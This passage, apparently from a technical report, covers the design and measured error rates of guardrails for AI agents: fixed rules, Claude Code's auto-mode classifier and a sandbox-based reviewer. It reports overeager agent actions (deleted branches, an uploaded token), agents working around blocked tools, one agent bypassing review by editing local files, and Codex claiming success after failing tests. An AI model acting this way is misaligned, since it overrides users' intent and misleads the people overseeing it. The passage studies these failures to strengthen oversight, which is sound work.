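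| Limit on an argument | A refund above $200 goes to staff | The amount in the call |
| Required earlier step | The agent must look up an order before refunding it | Earlier calls in the conversation |
| Running total | A customer can get $250 a day without approval | Earlier refunds, the customer's identity and the date |
| Sandbox boundary | A coding agent's programs can write to only one folder | The files and websites that a program tries to use |

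The operating system usually enforces a sandbox boundary, which covers every program the agent starts. The shop's agent can't start programs, so it needs only the other four.

### The refund rule as a program

Suppose the shop adds the daily limit of $250 per customer to its policy. Its refund rule could then look like this, where "block" and "ask staff" both end the check:

```
on refund(order_id, amount):
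    order = database.find(order_id)
    if order is missing:                        block
    if order.customer != signed_in_customer:    block
    if order_id not in orders_looked_up:        block
    if order.final_sale:                        block
    if days_since(order.delivered) > 30:        block
    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.price:     block

    total = refunded_today[signed_in_customer]
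    if amount > 200:                            ask staff
    if total + amount > 250:                    ask staff

    refunded_today[signed_in_customer] = total + amount
    allow
```

The customer's identity comes from her login and the order details come from the database. The agent supplies only the order number and the amount.

A customer who has had no refunds today now returns three items from three orders. All three orders pass the first six checks, so only the amounts matter:

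| Requested refund | Daily total if it runs | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 for a coffee machine | $180 | Runs | $180 |
| $90 for a toaster | $270 | Goes to staff | $180 |
| $60 for a fan | $240 | Runs | $240 |

The toaster refund is well under $200, so a rule that looked at each call separately would have let it run.

The pseudocode leaves out two details that a real program needs. If a staff member approves the toaster refund, the harness must add $90 to the total, which sends the fan refund to staff as well. The harness must also read and update the total in one step. Otherwise, if the coffee machine and toaster calls arrive together, the harness could check both against a total of zero and run both refunds.

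### What a rule can guarantee

If every refund goes through this rule and the facts it uses are correct, the agent can't pay a customer more than $250 in a day without approval, whatever the customer writes or the model outputs. A rule can provide this kind of guarantee, which a judge can't, but only for certain policies.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor that follows a program step by step and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step, after which nothing the program does can make the sequence of steps compliant. The monitor is limited to these policies because it has a record of what the program has done, but no information about what it will do next or would have done with other data. The daily limit is a safety property because the violation happens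 at the refund that takes the total above $250.

A monitor can't exactly enforce a ban on leaking information, because whether something is a leak can depend on what the program would have done with different data. If a bank's agent gives vaguer answers when an account is under investigation, the vagueness reveals the investigation, but a monitor can't detect this from a single conversation. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a file, which also blocks messages that contain nothing secret.

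A promise that every customer will eventually get an answer isn't a safety property either, because the answer could always come later. Setting a maximum wait makes it one, but a monitor that can only stop the agent still can't enforce it, since stopping the agent doesn't produce an answer. As Schneider points out, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

In *Edit automata* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also hold back a program's actions or insert new ones. These can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The monitor holds each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both.

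Holding back an agent's payment is often impractical because the agent may need the result before it can take its next step. Ray therefore analysed checks that must decide on each call before the call takes irreversible effect. Exact enforcement of a policy means that the check lets no violation through and never blocks or changes a call in a compliant sequence. In July 2026, Ray proved that this is possible only for safety properties, and only if the check can store the history it needs and receives true answers to any factual questions in the policy. Letting the check substitute another call, such as a smaller refund, doesn't make any more policies exactly enforceable.

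Ray illustrates the theorem with an assistant that sends email and makes payments:

- A check can exactly enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. It needs a running total for each recipient and a clock it can trust.
- "Never email personal data to anyone outside the approved list" is harder. Comparing an address with a list is easy, but only a fallible judge can decide whether the text contains personal data. The rule will therefore have a miss rate and a false-block rate.
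- No check can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by blocking alone. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money has gone. If it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the agent would have confirmed.

An operator can sometimes avoid the last problem by reversing the order of the steps. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" requires a step before the payment, so a rule can enforce it exactly.

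Rules can also contain mistakes, such as a condition that can never be true. Ray shows that software can't always find these. If a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero, no program can determine in every case whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Simple caps avoid this problem because their totals only grow and the rule compares them with fixed limits.

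### Violations that a working rule allows

The $180 refund on the wrong order passes every line of the pseudocode. The customer placed both orders, the agent looked up both, and the amount is within the limits (assuming the other order cost at least $180). The rule doesn't check which item the customer meant, and that information is only in the conversation. The shop could ask her to select the order from a list before any refund, and the rule could then compare her recorded selection with the order number in the call. She might still select the wrong order herself, but the agent could no longer cause the error by misreading her message.

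A rule also fails when the facts it relies on are wrong. If the shop's server changes the date at midnight in London, which is 4 p.m. in California, a Californian customer could get $250 at 3 p.m. and another $250 at 5 p.m. It would be worse to take the customer's identity from the call's arguments, because the model writes those. If the agent confused two customers, it could supply the wrong name along with the wrong order, and the check would pass because the two matched.

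Several permitted calls can add up to something the shop would never permit. The pseudocode compares each refund with the order's price but ignores earlier refunds on the same order, so the agent could refund the $60 fan four times in one day, for a total of $240. A running total for each order would fix this. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file deals with a similar case, in which each action is harmless alone but the two together can leak the file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. Keeping that record is easier than thinking of each dangerous combination in advance, which someone still has to do.

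### Rules that allow too much

Many users of coding agents write very broad rules to avoid constant permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Allowing Python is almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files, contact websites or start other programs.

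It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. Anthropic had an interest in showing that users' own rules work badly, because it published the figures to promote auto mode, in which a model reviews commands and the broadest of these rules don't apply.

A rule that lets an agent run Python checks the text of the command, which often doesn't show what the program will do. A sandbox works better here because it limits which files and websites the program can reach. It can't prevent damage inside those limits, so a program that is allowed to write to the project folder can still delete the project.

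Even a narrow list of tools can allow many calls that a task doesn't need. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the 97 ordinary user tasks in AgentDojo. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a letter from the landlord and adjust the rent payment, which should become 1,200. The researchers generated calls that the task doesn't need, such as setting the rent to 0.01, changing a different payment or reading a different file, and checked whether each guardrail would allow them. Across all tasks, they tested 3,551 distinct calls, including the ones the tasks needed.

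The measurement counts dangerous calls more heavily. An unneeded call has a weight of 1 if it only reads the user's own data, and 27 if it is irreversible and affects money or other people. Unneeded privilege is then:

unneeded privilege = weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls

Allowing exactly the tools each task needed, without limiting their arguments, left 35.5% of the unneeded privilege open. Rules that also fixed the exact arguments left only 0.2% open, but Sharma and colleagues wrote those rules from the benchmark's answer key, which operators don't have. Five real guardrails in their standard form scored between 8.1% and 30.1%.

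The benchmark's own tests confirm only 27% of the labels. The others depend on how the researchers constructed the calls, and some of the "unneeded" calls, such as checking an account balance, are harmless. Changing the weights altered the scores but mostly preserved the ranking. The large gap between limiting tools and limiting arguments is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. An operator's tool list would probably allow even more unneeded calls, because it has to cover a whole job. For example, the shop's agent can issue refunds even when a customer has asked only for a delivery date.

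### Turning a written policy into rules

Someone has to translate the operator's policy into rules like the pseudocode. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a small language for this. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition, and an action to take if the condition is true. For the shop's limit, the event is a refund request, the condition is an amount above $200, and the action is to ask staff. The action can also make the agent re-examine what it has done. The developers applied the language to agents that run code, agents with physical bodies, and self-driving cars. In other systems that Ray lists, a language model writes the checking code, sometimes with a formal proof that the code is correct.

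A proof can show that code meets a formal specification, but not that the specification matches what the operator meant. The $200 limit could apply to each refund, each order or each customer, and the start of the 30-day return period is also ambiguous.

Three of the guardrails that Sharma and colleagues tested have a model write the restrictions, which a program then enforces. In Progent, the model lists the permitted tools and arguments for each task and updates the list as results arrive. In AC4A, the model writes the permissions once, from the user's request and the tool descriptions. In CaMeL, the model writes a program for the task, and CaMeL then tracks where each piece of data came from. The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the restrictions.

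| Guardrail | Unneeded privilege left open | Required calls allowed | Tasks completed without → with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 10.3% | 90% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 72% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 86.6% → 64.9% |

All three left far less open than a list of tools did. The differences in the first column are too small to rank them, but their effects on ordinary work varied widely. Progent had no net effect on the number of completed tasks, while AC4A lowered the completion rate by 35 percentage points. A single blocked call can make an agent fail the whole task.

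None of the three systems allowed the correct rent payment while blocking the wrong ones. The correct amount was 1,200, and the wrong amounts tested were 12,000, 0 and 0.01. Progent allowed all four amounts and CaMeL blocked all four. AC4A allowed all four when Sonnet 5 wrote its permissions and blocked all four when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them. The model writes these permissions before the agent reads the landlord's letter, which gives the new rent, so they can only leave the amount open or restrict it to a guess.

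Updating the restrictions during a task reduces unneeded privilege. When Sharma and colleagues turned off Progent's updates, the unneeded privilege it left open rose from 10.3% to 16%, while the share of required calls it allowed barely changed. But the updates also caused a new kind of error, in which Progent allowed 16 calls at one point in a task and refused the same calls at another, though they were legitimate at both.

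The translation can also vary from run to run. In three runs of AC4A on identical input, the unneeded privilege it left open ranged from 9.6% to 13.6%, and any two runs differed on 7% to 9% of the calls. With Haiku 4.5 in place of Sonnet 5, all three guardrails allowed fewer of the required calls.

These systems write new restrictions for every task, usually with nobody to review them. A shop would have an easier job because it could translate its policy into rules once, have staff correct them, and keep using them until the policy changed.

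### Rules in a file and rules outside the model

Programmers often put rules for a coding agent in an instruction file like the one Tsuchida and colleagues tested. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page rules file with a gate, a program that sits between the agent and a web service and blocks requests to forbidden addresses.

Three coding agents worked on tasks that could lead them to break a rule. In some, the approved address rejected the agent's request, while an old address marked "do not use" would have worked. In others, the agent's access token had expired, and a more powerful one was in a file that the task didn't require. Still others contained planted instructions. The agents' usual permission prompts were turned off.

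The agents rarely broke the rules. They made forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate blocked all of those requests. Another 45 runs had no gate, and the file contained only neutral text. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those runs, although the service refused 3 of them.

These results can't show whether the rules file made agents behave better. Five attempts are too few for a comparison, and a mistake in Dhuri's script meant that agents with the rules file never ran these tasks without the gate. The gate's perfect record is unsurprising, since Dhuri had listed the forbidden addresses in advance. The gate would not have stopped a harmful request to an address missing from the list.

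The rules file had a clearer effect on ordinary programming. Dhuri gave four agents small programming projects and checked their work with tests the agents couldn't read. OpenAI's Codex passed 99.0% of these tests without the file and 67.7% with it. One rule required a unique key for any function that might receive the same request twice, such as one that takes payments, so that a repeated request has no further effect. Another rule was to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex added the key requirement to functions where the task hadn't specified it, and the tests failed because they didn't send a key. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported success although it had failed more than half of the tests.

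Codex's reading of the file was defensible, and Dhuri wrote both the file and the tests alone. But the other three agents read the same file differently, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. A gate's rule can also be badly written, but the gate applies it the same way to every agent.

Enforced limits can also make an agent worse at its job. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks with and without limits enforced by the operating system. Under the strictest limits, the agents had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders and could contact only about 200 listed websites. Every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more to run, but the size of each effect varied between agents. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its cost rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell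 by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%.

Seven of the tasks became impossible because they required something the limits forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents seldom gave up when the limits blocked them. More runs ended with the agent out of time or with a wrong solution, and agents often spent effort on workarounds such as building a blocked tool from its source code. Davidovich and colleagues hadn't told the agents about the limits, so the agents learned of them only from error messages. Describing the limits in a rules file might have saved some of this effort, but the experiment didn't test that. It also didn't measure how much harm the limits would prevent.

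By running the benchmark's own solution to each task under the limits, the researchers could predict fairly well on which tasks agents would succeed less often. Where that solution still worked, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. Where it failed but another solution was possible, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before using its refund rule, the shop could similarly run last month's correct refunds through it and count how many the rule would have blocked or sent to staff.

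## Model-based review of actions before they run

Unlike a fixed rule, a model given the conversation and the proposed call might work out which order a customer meant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses such a model to review actions in a setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the design and reports its error rates.

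Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic believes many had stopped paying attention to what they approved. Others turned the requests off and let the agent run unchecked. In auto mode, a model reviews these actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for one plan. It has since become the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

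The reviewer mainly targets overeager actions, which are meant to help but go beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of such actions, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches (separate lines of work on shared code). Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

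### Which calls the classifier reviews

Auto mode sorts every tool call into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tools | Reading files, searching code, calls covered by the user's own narrow rules | Runs without review |
| Edits inside the project | Creating or changing a file in the project folder | Runs without review |
| Everything else | Shell commands, web requests, outside services, changes to files elsewhere | Goes to the classifier |

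Edits inside the project skip the classifier because reviewing each one would slow down routine coding. Programmers can also inspect and reverse these edits later if the project is under version control.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's own messages and everything the tools returned. Anthropic says the agent's messages are removed because the agent might write a persuasive but wrong justification, such as that the user had already approved the action, and the classifier might accept it. Tool results are removed because they can contain instructions that an attacker has planted.

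When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. Withholding both of these and the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding tool results from the classifier makes some mistakes harder to catch. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent requests the cancellation of "job abc123". The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

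The classifier is instructed to compare the call with a list of forbidden actions, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user authorised. The default list of forbidden actions has more than 20 rules, covering actions such as irreversible deletion, disabling logs and pushing code past review. Users can edit both lists and specify which websites and storage services to trust. The classifier must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts only as a question.

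The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs. If it does, the second stage gives the model the same input but asks it to reason in writing before it decides. Most calls pass the first stage, so few need the extra computation of written reasoning.

When the second stage also flags a call, the harness returns the refusal to the agent as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. A false block therefore usually means one extra attempt, although any block can change what the agent does later. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, the harness ends the run.

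### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of calls:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release a call that the first stage flagged, but it can't block one that the first stage passed, so adding it can only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate. Of the calls that the first stage flagged, the second stage released about 95% of the permitted ones, but only about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks (calculated from the table). In 10,000 ordinary calls, wrong stops fell from about 850 to 40. Many users would probably turn off a tool that wrongly stopped them 850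 times.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it represents only nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, it took the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. It also sometimes treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

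Consent is harder to judge than danger because it depends on what a vague request covers. Developers can write a rule for force-pushes, which are risky in nearly any project, but no list can settle what "clean up" covers. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A reviewer for the shop would have the same difficulty if a customer wrote "please sort this out" and the agent requested a refund.

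Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully review every action. The size of the second group would have to be measured.

### The comparison with human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people review commands. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

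The testers stopped 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so a second review by these testers would have caught only six more. Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

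These percentages may not apply to a company's own engineers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. Each tester faced just one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after catching one. Anthropic also paid for the study and used it to justify making auto mode the default.

The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the March results suggest that the classifier is better at recognising danger than at judging whether the user consented. It could easily miss more than 11% of actions that are dangerous only because the user didn't authorise them. The published results also omit how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053.

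Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This gap is consistent with inattention to permission requests, but doesn't prove it. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. The rates also depend on which sessions were flagged. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems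 themselves.

### Ambiguous requests on servers

An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete git branches. They made many of the requests vague and placed permitted targets next to forbidden ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when there was another job with almost the same name that the agent had to leave alone. A fixed policy determined which targets each request covered.

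The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus compared each one with the policy. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 160 reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

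The agent often couldn't find the program it needed, such as the one for cancelling jobs, so it removed entries directly from the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. These edits ran without review because the file was in the project folder. Of the 51 unsafe edits, 49 came from requests to delete stored files, where the overall miss rate was 92.9%.

These edits attracted attention because they show a gap in the design, but without them the miss rate would only fall from 81% to 70.3%. They also depend on the test's setup, in which simulated services kept their records in local files. On a real cluster, editing a local list wouldn't usually cancel anyone's job. The gap is more serious for projects whose files control live systems, such as settings that another program applies automatically.

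The unsafe actions that auto mode reviewed and allowed are more worrying. Anthropic says auto mode should, for example, block an agent from deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up, or from cancelling the job whose name is the closest match. In Ji and colleagues' versions of these tasks, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unsafe branch deletions and 17 of 32 unsafe job cancellations.

The classifier may have missed unsafe actions partly because it doesn't receive tool results. If the agent listed the jobs to find out who owned each one, the classifier didn't receive that list. It may have relied instead on how broad an action looked. The miss rate was 94.4% for requests about one named target and 77.6% for the broadest requests, although differences in the mix of tasks explain some of this gap. When the request concerned live or shared systems, the classifier blocked more unsafe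 actions, but its false-block rate also rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

Overall, auto mode made little difference on these tasks. The agent safely completed 32.8% of them with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks. Most of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the share completed safely rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

Ji and colleagues point out that their 81% miss rate is compatible with Anthropic's 17%. Their requests were designed to be difficult, while Anthropic's overeager actions came from ordinary work. An operator whose users give clear instructions should expect a miss rate well below 81%, but one whose agents work among many similarly named resources could have a rate much higher than 17%.

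The classifier has changed since this test in April 2026. It now receives the current state of the code repository before reviewing a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether code is going to a public or private destination. After Anthropic added context of this kind, the miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement suggests that missing facts had caused some of the errors, although those attacks differ from ordinary mistakes.

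### Who gave the instruction

One clear benefit of withholding tool results is that every instruction in the classifier's input comes from the user. A reviewer that receives tool results must distinguish a request in the user's message from the same words in an email the agent opened.

Ray tested whether judge models take into account who gave an instruction, using pairs of records that differed only in that respect. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, guessing scores 0.5. The judge with 3 billion parameters scored 0.561, and the one with 7 billion scored 0.967, so adding context to a small judge's input may help an operator very little. Even the higher score isn't an estimate of accuracy in real use, because the records explicitly stated the source of each instruction.

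When agents delegate work, the source of an instruction can be harder to identify. When Claude Code's main agent gives a task to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's record. A classifier that received only this record would treat the main agent's instruction as the user's consent. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the main agent hands over the task, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison. The shop would need a similar check if it had a front-desk agent that passed refunds to a second agent.

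### Reviewing clicks on a screen

Some agents operate ordinary desktop programs with clicks and keystrokes instead of commands. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested reviewers for these agents. The reviewer receives the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the screen and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe.

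The best reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. It made no mistakes on actions from ordinary tasks, but it was right only half the time on 58 actions from tasks where the researchers had added a hazard. In one such task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser's history also contains other sites. Deleting the whole history does what the user asked but also destroys records the user wanted to keep.

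The researchers then ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 45 tasks with added hazards. Without a reviewer, it completed 28 safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini reviewing each action, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely. The reviewer turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been completed safely without it.

A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, and both models date from 2025. Still, the result shows that the 79.9% accuracy could mislead an operator choosing a reviewer, because much of it came from actions that were easy to judge, and the hazards that misled the agent usually misled the reviewer too.

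### Showing the reviewer what a command does

A screenshot shows the computer's state before an action, not what the action will change. The text of a command can reveal even less. For example, "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project's build file lists under "clean", which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

In October 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, presented a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. (They are a different team from the one behind TRACE.) Caper works as follows:

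1. It saves a copy of the sandbox in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. It writes a short report of the effects, such as changed files, attempted connections and the reading of stored passwords.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

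To test this, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that receives only the request and the command cannot tell the two versions apart.

Claude Code's auto mode failed to prevent harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. When Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with Caper and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 6.9%. The share of matching safe tasks in which a command was wrongly blocked also fell, from 3.9% to 2.0%.

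The user had asked for the command but not for the hidden damage, so auto mode's weakness here differs from the mistakes about consent that Anthropic found. Anthropic's classifier is supposed to examine a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, since the tool call that created the script contains its text. But in these tasks the tool was already in the project, and the classifier doesn't receive the contents of files.

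The 62.7% was not measured on auto mode as Anthropic runs it. The agent in this test was GLM-5.3-Flash, and the classifier ran on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of a Claude model. The researchers also designed the test around the kind of harm that Caper is built to detect. The gain was smaller on SABER, another team's benchmark, where harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode's classifier and 10.0% with Caper in its place. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable reviewer, but Wu and colleagues didn't include it because by default it examines only requests that would leave the sandbox.

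They also varied what the reviewer received, this time outside Claude Code:

| Reviewer's input | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins with a false block |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | – |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by the model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed by running the command | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, this reviewer prevented most of the harm by blocking commands too readily, including a command in more than half of the matched safe cases. Having the model predict the effects reduced harm further but did not reduce the false blocks, because its predictions of what the tool would do were still uncertain. Observing the effects removed nearly all the false blocks.

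The reviewer did slightly worse when it also saw the rest of the conversation. With only the command and its observed effects, it allowed harm in 1.0% of tasks and blocked no safe twins. This result is probably specific to these tasks, none of which asked the agent to destroy the file. If a user might want the file deleted, the reviewer has to know what the user asked for.

A report of an action's effects doesn't make up for a weak reviewer. Giving a less capable model the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

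Who judges the effects, and when, also matters. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, gives the agent itself a summary of the changes after each command and lets it undo them. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. The agent undid nothing in 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Running commands in the sandbox first adds fairly little time. The median review took about 3.2 seconds, almost the same as a review without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to each allowed command. But Caper can reverse only what happens inside the sandbox, not an email, a payment or a change on someone else's server.

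The shop therefore couldn't test a refund by issuing it. Instead, the harness could look up what the refund would do and give the reviewer a line such as "This refunds $180 for a desk" along with the customer's complaint about a faulty lamp, which would be enough to catch the mistake. Under auto mode's design, the reviewer would see only the order number, because the item's name comes from a tool result. The harness should take the name directly from the order database, since an agent that has confused the two orders might describe the desk as the lamp.

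## Measuring the failure rates of one check

The error rates in earlier sections come from other organisations' traffic, policies and test sets, and they rarely carry over. An operator that wants to know how often its own check fails has to measure it, in five steps:

1. Define what counts as a violation.
2. Choose the traffic to measure.
3. Label a sample of it.
4. Calculate the miss rate and the false-block rate.
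5. State how uncertain both rates are.

### Defining a violation and choosing the traffic

The definition has to settle awkward cases before labelling starts. For example, the shop must decide whether it counts if its agent promises that a final-sale jacket can be returned, then corrects itself one message later. It must also decide whether to count replies, tool calls or whole conversations, because each gives a different rate. Labellers need the same facts that a good check would need. Without the product record, they would pass the jacket reply just as the filter did, and the measured miss rate would be too low.

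The traffic should be a random sample of what the check processed. Complaints are a poor substitute, since a customer who gets a refund she wasn't entitled to has no reason to complain. Pinterest measures how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rate correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

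To measure how often a check misses violations, somebody has to label some of the items it passed, because every miss is among them. The log of blocked items is short and full of violations, but it can only show how many blocks were wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop's filter judges 100,000 replies in a month, passes 99,000 and blocks 1,000. Staff label a random sample from each group.

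| Filter's decision | Replies | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations | Estimated permitted replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 99,000 | 500 | 2 | 396 | 98,604 |
| Blocked | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 600 | 400 |

Two violations in 500 is 0.4%, and 0.4% of 99,000 is 396. The two rates are then:

miss rate = 396 ÷ (396 + 600) = 40%

false-block rate = 400 ÷ (400 + 98,604) = 0.4%

The filter lets through two in every five violations, but a manager who knew only that 99.6% of the passed replies were fine might think it was excellent.

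The 40% is very uncertain because it depends on just two bad replies. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For 2 bad replies in 500, a standard method (Wilson's) gives an interval of 0.11% to 1.45%. This corresponds to 109 to 1,432 missed violations, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 70%. A more cautious method, Clopper–Pearson, puts the lower end near 7%. Uncertainty in the blocked sample would move the miss rate by only about three percentage points either way.

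### Labelling more of the suspicious replies

Most of the 500 labels went to replies such as delivery dates, which were almost certainly fine. The shop can spend its labels better by using the filter's scores. Suppose 2,200 of the passed replies scored just below the threshold. Staff label 100 of these and 400 of the rest:

| Passed replies | Number | Labelled | Violations found | Replies each label stands for | Estimated violations |
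|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,200 | 100 | 18 | 22 | 396 |
| All others | 96,800 | 400 | 0 | 242 | 0 |

The weights in the fifth column are essential because staff deliberately looked where violations were likely. Without the weights, 18 violations in 500 labels would wrongly suggest that 3.6% of passed replies, or 3,564 in all, were bad.

The estimate is still 396, but the interval for the miss rate shrinks from 15–70% to about 30–69%, with most of the improvement at the lower end. Although the sample of 400 ordinary replies contained no violations, there could still be hundreds among the other 96,400, and one violation in the sample would have added 242 to the estimate. Lowering the upper end takes more labels. With four times as many labels in each group and the same proportions, the interval would be about 35% to 52%, compared with 25% to 57% for 2,000 labels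 spread at random.

The same weakness appears in a real study, *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which tests a model that searches police crash reports for pregnant people. Reviewers labelled a larger share of the ambiguous reports, so each labelled report represented a different number of unlabelled ones. They found one pregnancy that the model had missed, which represented 4.9 reports. The 27 correct rejections represented about 1,477 reports, or 55 each on average. If one of those 27 had been a miss, the estimated total of misses could have risen from about 5 to about 60.

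Pinterest samples in a similar way every day. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models, and even items without a score can be selected. The score affects only which items get a label, not what the label is. In production, this method put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as selecting by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, however, a very strong preference for high scores made the interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate preference did, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the result.

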